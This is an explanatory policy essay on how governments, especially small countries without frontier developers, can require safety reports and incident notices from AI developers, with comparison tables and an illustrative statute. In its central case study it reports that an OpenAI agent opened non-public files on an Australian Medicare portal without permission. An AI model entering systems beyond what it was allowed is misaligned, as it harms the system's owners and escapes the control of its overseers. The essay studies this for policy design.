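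| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Over 10^26 operations; revenue and spending for the heavier duties | Release report; from large developers, also a framework, audits and internal-use summaries | The public and the Under Secretary of Commerce | At release; internal-use summaries normally every three months | Usually up to $1 million per violation per day |
| June 2026 order | A secret level of cyber ability, and the developer's consent | Access to the model itself | Federal agencies | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | None |

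When a developer cooperates, the timing and content of the information it gives officials matter most. The June order is the weakest instrument, but on paper it gives the government the best information, because it can give officials a month to run their own tests. Under the EU Code, California's law and the FRONTIER Act, officials may not see the release report until the day customers get the model, and they start with the developer's account of its own tests.

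Penalties and enforcement powers matter more when a developer doesn't cooperate. Suppose a company with $20 billion in revenue wants to release a dangerous model next week without telling anyone. It can ignore the June order without legal penalty. California could seek at most $1 million for the missing report. The EU could fine the company hundreds of millions of euros and have the model restricted or withdrawn. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the model after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, but might learn of the danger only after the release.

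The choice between 10^25 and 10^26 operations makes less difference to such a company, because its largest models will probably exceed both. It has more effect on smaller developers and on how many reports an agency has to read.

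## How a country without such a law could write one

Many governments have no frontier AI developer of their own to regulate. Their ministries, banks and hospitals use models trained by companies in the United States or China. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called such dependence a question of "democratic power" as well as national security, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. Such a government usually can't inspect the training run, but it can set conditions on what foreign developers sell to its people.

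### Leverage over foreign developers

Market access is the broadest form of leverage because it doesn't depend on where the developer trained the model. Australian ministers said in November 2026 that their planned duties would cover "all frontier AI companies that wish to operate in Australia", according to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*. To enforce such a condition, a court needs a person or company within its jurisdiction. South Korea requires large foreign AI companies to appoint a domestic representative, and other countries could copy that rule.

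A government can also refuse to buy AI services from a developer that has not filed its reports. This is quick to introduce and often needs no new statute. But ministries then lose a tool they may need, and the refusal puts no pressure on a developer that gives its model away.

Data-centre rules help mainly countries where developers want to build. Belfield's 2024 paper proposes that governments let a company accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if it accepts oversight. In October, an Australian parliamentary committee suggested a milder condition. Companies that train frontier models in Australia would give the country's signals intelligence agency early access to them (UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*). A company can avoid that condition by training elsewhere. Governments can also require cloud providers to check who rents large clusters, but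 Ansari points out that a customer refused by one provider can split the work among several providers or countries.

Computer Weekly reports that Australia also wants large data centres to underwrite their own new power supply. Every condition makes a site less attractive, so a government has to decide how much of its bargaining power to use on electricity and how much on AI safety.

### What limits that leverage

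Suppose a developer has worldwide revenue of $20 billion a year, including $300 million from one mid-sized country, where it makes $75 million in profit. It would have no reason to leave that market over a reporting law that cost it $3 million a year. It might leave if the law forced it to retrain its model for $200 million, or if it faced a fine of 3% of worldwide revenue, which would be $600 million, or eight years of local profit. A country of this size can probably get reports and incident notices, and perhaps access for testers, but it can't expect to change how the developer builds its models.

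Technology companies have responded to national rules both by complying and by withdrawing services. When Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data in 2023, ChatGPT was unavailable there for about four weeks, and OpenAI made changes to restore it. The same year, Meta stopped showing news in Canada instead of paying publishers under a new law. If a developer withdraws a frontier model from a country, local companies can no longer use it to find and repair their own security flaws, while attackers abroad can still use it to find them.

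Trade pressure from the United States also limits what a country can require. Canada dropped its tax on digital services in June 2025, two days after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. A government that copied its requirements from California law would be harder to accuse of singling out American companies, though that might not protect it.

The United States can also cut off other countries' access to models. Its export-control directive of June 2026 withdrew Anthropic's two most advanced models from everyone who was not American, according to Information Age's *Call to action*. The Trump administration had also blocked testing bodies outside the United States from examining frontier models, although Britain's AI Security Institute has since resumed its tests (Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). A country's conditions on market access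 will not help if the developer's own government forbids it to comply with them.

Small regulators may not have enough staff to use the reports they receive. After Australia announced its plan, the head of the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked about the people who would test models, "Where are those people in the plan?" (Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*).

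### Six countries

CSIS compared nine frontier AI frameworks in an analysis running to June 2026. None of them is a law or bill from the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada, Brazil, India or Vietnam, though some of these countries have other kinds of AI laws or bills.

The British government promised in July 2024 to legislate for developers of "the most powerful artificial intelligence models". Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech* (2026) found no bill or consultation some 20 months later, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reported none by mid-September 2026. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a private member's bill to ban artificial superintelligence, but it has no government backing. The bill's definition of superintelligence, quoted in Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), depends on whether a system could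 seriously damage national security by neutralising or circumventing human authorities. This is a capability threshold, but meeting it would lead to a ban, not a reporting duty.

On 12 October, Narayan announced amendments to a cybersecurity bill already before Parliament. The amendments cover the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told ITPro that the plans put no obligation on AI developers and that the reporting duty might apply only to the "victims", meaning the operators of essential services.

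Australia has changed direction twice. In November 2024, a Senate committee recommended that a new law list general-purpose models among high-risk uses of AI (Parliament of Australia, *Final report* (2024)). That trigger would not need a compute threshold, but it could cover a student's chatbot as well as OpenAI's most capable model. The Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, preferred to rely on existing laws to avoid discouraging innovation, according to White & Case's *Australian AI Update*. In December 2025, the government put its ten planned "mandatory guardrails" on hold (Johnson, *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan* (2025)).

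Australia's November 2026 plan would require companies to keep models secure throughout development, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly, publish safety frameworks and follow updated standards. None of these six duties is to report on a particular model before its release. The government describes frontier AI as the most sophisticated models "at the cutting edge", which isn't yet a threshold. The bill may also come later than planned. In October the government aimed to introduce it by the end of 2026, but after the November announcement ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*, relaying Reuters, gave 2027.

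The other four countries' main texts regulate particular uses or kinds of AI, or rely on guidance. In March 2024, India's IT ministry went further and told platforms to get government permission before offering undertested models to the public, but it dropped the requirement about two weeks later.

| Country | Main text | Compute or capability trigger | Pre-release duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Planned amendments to the cybersecurity bill; Sobel's bill | None announced for the amendments; capability in Sobel's bill | None |
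| Australia | Government plan of November 2026 | Undecided | Not among the six duties |
| Canada | Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a bill that lapsed in January 2025 | None; it covered "high-impact" systems | Lapsed with the bill |
| Brazil | Bill 2338/2023, as the Senate passed it in December 2024 | No compute figure; extra duties for general-purpose AI with systemic risk | Risk assessment by the developer |
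| India | Government guidelines of November 2025 | None | None |
| Vietnam | AI law of December 2025 | None; duties depend on the risk of the system in use | Notice to the ministry for medium- and high-risk systems |

### The Medicare portal case

Australia's experience is a good test of which duties would help such a country. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent looking for information about public health spending opened non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found out in August, while checking for misaligned behaviour by its models. It emailed a general inbox on 10 September, and the message took several more days to reach the national cybersecurity centre, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*.

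If the intrusion happened in June and OpenAI discovered it in August, it went unnoticed for 32 to 91 days. OpenAI then took 10 to 40 days to send the email.

| Duty | Likely effect in this case |
|---|---|
| Report at release | None, because the model was still in training |
| Early notice that a model will cross a compute threshold | The government might have known that the model existed, but not what it had done |
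| Quarterly summary of risk from internal use | Nothing about the intrusion on 30 June, and the next summary would have been due 20 days after the email |
| Incident report within 15 days of discovery | Due between 16 August and 15 September, so possibly later than the email |
| Incident report within 72 hours of discovery | Due between 4 August and 3 September, at least a week before the email |
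| Incident report by the hacked organisation | Probably none, because the government learned of the intrusion from OpenAI |
| Monitoring of agents during training | Earlier discovery, if the monitoring worked |

Pre-release reporting would therefore have changed almost nothing. A short deadline for reporting incidents would have helped, but the longest delay was probably before OpenAI noticed, and only better monitoring could have shortened it. The days lost in a government inbox were partly Australia's fault, and a law could prevent this from happening again by naming an office that answers at any hour.

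The agent accessed no sensitive personal data and hurt nobody, so California's law might not have required a report. A better definition of an incident would cover any case where a model enters someone else's system without permission.

HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent broke no current law and that police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, so no court has tested whether it did. The government-commissioned rapid review suggested a new offence of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by a model. The threat of prosecution might make developers more careful, but it could also make them slower to admit wrongdoing. Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) describes the parliamentary committee's answer, a "limited-use" rule. Regulators could not impose penalties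 based on what a company had to tell certain authorities about potential unauthorised activity, but they could still investigate independently and penalise what they found.

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament in October that they would welcome mandatory incident reporting, according to ČT24. They acknowledged that reporting was then voluntary. A government should need to use little of its leverage to impose a duty that the main developers say they want.

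Pre-release reports serve a different purpose, because they can warn of a model that works as intended but would be dangerous in the wrong hands. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* likewise separately mentions that governments want to know that developers have tested a model before deployment and that they want to hear about serious harm within their borders. A country that wants both kinds of warning has to write two separate duties into its law.

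### An illustrative statute

The following illustrative provisions are not a law or bill in any country. They suit a country with no frontier developer, a cybersecurity agency that is always on call, and an AI safety institute with about twenty staff.

1. *Trigger.* The law covers a general-purpose model available in the country if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, or if the EU has classified it as having systemic risk. A developer with one covered model must report incidents involving any of its models, released or not.
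2. *Duty.* The developer files the fullest safety report it has written on the model for any other government or for the public, with a short supplement on local risks. If no such report exists, it writes one. It also monitors its agents and reports incidents.
3. *Recipient.* The safety institute receives model reports in confidence and publishes a short summary of each. The cybersecurity agency receives incident reports.
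4. *Moment.* The developer gives notice 14 days before it offers the model locally and files the report by the day of release. It reports incidents within 72 hours of reasonably suspecting them.
5. *Penalty.* The maximum fine is 10% of the developer's annual revenue in the country or $5 million, whichever is higher. A court can suspend the local service of a developer that repeatedly refuses to file.

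To define which models trigger reporting, a drafter could copy the EU's threshold, copy the American one, or cover any model that a developer has already reported to another regulator. Four hypothetical models show how these options differ. The third option covers the fourth model only if it includes models that a regulator has designated on its own initiative.

| Model | Over 10^25 | Over 10^26 | Notified or designated elsewhere |
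|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^26 FLOP, sold worldwide | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| 3 × 10^25 FLOP, sold in the EU | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| 4 × 10^25 FLOP, sold in neither the EU nor the United States | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| 6 × 10^24 FLOP, designated by the European Commission | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

A threshold of 10^26 operations would produce the fewest filings and match the American and South Korean figures. But the country would not receive reports that developers already write for the EU on models between the EU's lower threshold and 10^26.

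If the law relies on other regulators' notices, the institute does not have to check any calculations, and the law updates automatically when the EU changes its rules. But this also lets foreign legislators decide whom the law covers. If the Commission raised its threshold to 10^26, or if Congress overrode California's law, some models would no longer be covered, without a vote in the national parliament. Some constitutions also limit how far a statute can adopt future changes in foreign law. The illustrative statute combines the EU's figure with the EU's classifications, so a change in EU rules can add models but cannot remove any above 10^25.

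A low threshold would give the institute more reports to read. If developers filed 40 reports a year and each took three working days to read, the institute would need 120 days, or a little over half of one employee's year. If the law instead required 30 days of national testing for each model, the total would be 1,200 days, or more than a year's work for five employees. A low threshold is therefore manageable if the law requires only a report. Fixed compute thresholds become outdated, so the minister should review the figure every year and have the power to raise or lower it.

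The duty to report incidents depends on whether the developer already has a covered model on the market, because the model in the Medicare intrusion was an unfinished prototype. If the duty depended on the model involved, a developer could argue that a half-trained model hadn't yet reached the compute threshold. This leaves a gap, because a new company wouldn't have to report incidents until its first release.

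**Duty.** Reusing a report written for another government takes the developer little work and gives a small country more detail than it could easily demand alone. But EU law requires developers to assess risks at EU level, so a Model Report might not discuss another country's elections or whether a model's safeguards work in Vietnamese. The supplement covers such questions. The monitoring duty addresses the gap between June and August, but the regulator will find it hard to prove that monitoring on a foreign company's servers was inadequate.

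**Recipient.** Reporting to two recipients is less convenient than reporting to one, but the two do different work. A report on biological risk can take days to read, while an intrusion requires action within hours. Keeping reports confidential encourages developers to disclose more but weakens public scrutiny, and a short public summary only partly restores it. Developers can also report more openly to the cybersecurity agency because it has no power to fine them. The law should include the limited-use protection, with an exception for false reports.

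**Timing.** The notice gives staff time to plan their reading, but the developer may have to fix its launch date earlier than it would like. A compulsory two-week wait between the full report and local release would let officials object before release. But attackers abroad would already have the model, and local defenders would get it two weeks late. A wait makes more sense in a country large enough to delay the worldwide launch. Without a wait, the institute may read the report only after local customers have begun using the model.

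**Penalty.** The maximum fine for the developer with $300 million in local revenue is $30 million, far more than the $3 million cost of complying but less than the $75 million in annual profit it would lose by leaving. A California-style maximum of $1 million would be less than the cost of complying, so a developer might simply pay it. The $5 million minimum is for developers with few local sales, but it might lead a small company to withdraw, and a court can't collect it from a foreign developer with no local assets. The law therefore requires every covered developer with paying customers to appoint a representative. The government may still be unable to enforce the law against someone who uploads free weights from abroad, or against an owner with no local business whose agent breaks into local systems. It would have to ask for help from the authorities where that person or company is based.

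### Foreign reports or national testing

A country that reads only foreign reports relies on what developers say about their own models. A national institute can check some of those claims, but testing takes rare skills. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), American testers at first thought two flaws in ChatGPT Agent were useless to an attacker, but later used them to take over a computer. A less expert team might have stopped at that first judgment and declared the product safe.

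Small institutes can divide the work. The British and Australian institutes have agreed to share research and open the way for staff exchanges, according to the UK Government's *UK and Australia pact on fast moving AI security risks*. The Australian committee wants evaluators to have "employee-like access" to developers' systems, and suggests that companies training abroad could provide this access through the international network of safety institutes, Piper Alderman reports. That would spare developers a separate inspection by each country. But it depends on the United States allowing its companies to cooperate, and the US government blocked foreign testers earlier in 2026.

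Confidentiality is a problem for both reports and tests. California exempts the summaries of internal-use risk from its public-records law, but that doesn't protect a copy in another country, so a national law would need its own exemption. The law should also require the report directly from the developer, because the EU's AI Office may not be free to pass on what it received in confidence. American export rules could also prevent a company from sending other countries technical details about cyberattacks or weapons. The law could let developers withhold such details if they say what they have left out and which rule applies.

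Every copy of a sensitive report is another target for thieves. The Medicare case exposed weaknesses in older government systems, and Australia's Home Affairs department has ordered a government-wide stocktake by March 2027, according to iTnews. Officials could read the most dangerous sections on the developer's secure servers instead of keeping copies.

Duplicate reporting does little for safety, as opponents of overlapping regimes argue, but it would take a large company a modest number of hours. If twenty countries each required a new 40-hour report on six models a year, one developer would spend 4,800 hours on them, the work of fewer than three full-time employees. With a shared report and a four-hour supplement for each country, it would spend 480 hours plus the time needed to write the shared reports. The saving matters more to a smaller developer whose training compute is just above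 10^25 floating-point operations. A stronger objection is that the rules might contradict each other. An incident might be reportable in one country but not in another, and engineers might have to answer questions from twenty sets of lawyers during an attack.

A common form would remove much of this problem. CSIS found that all nine frameworks it compared cover safety frameworks, their publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation, so the main contents are already similar. The OECD's Jerry Sheehan says in New Telegraph's *OECD* that voluntary reporting with common reference points can "reduce regulatory fragmentation". The OECD's existing questionnaire covers a company's general practices, so governments would have to add a section on each new model.

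With a common report, a small institute could spend its testing time on what other countries are unlikely to check. For example, Brazilian testers could check whether a model refuses dangerous requests as reliably in Portuguese as in English, and Australian testers could check whether an agent can break into a copy of an outdated government portal.
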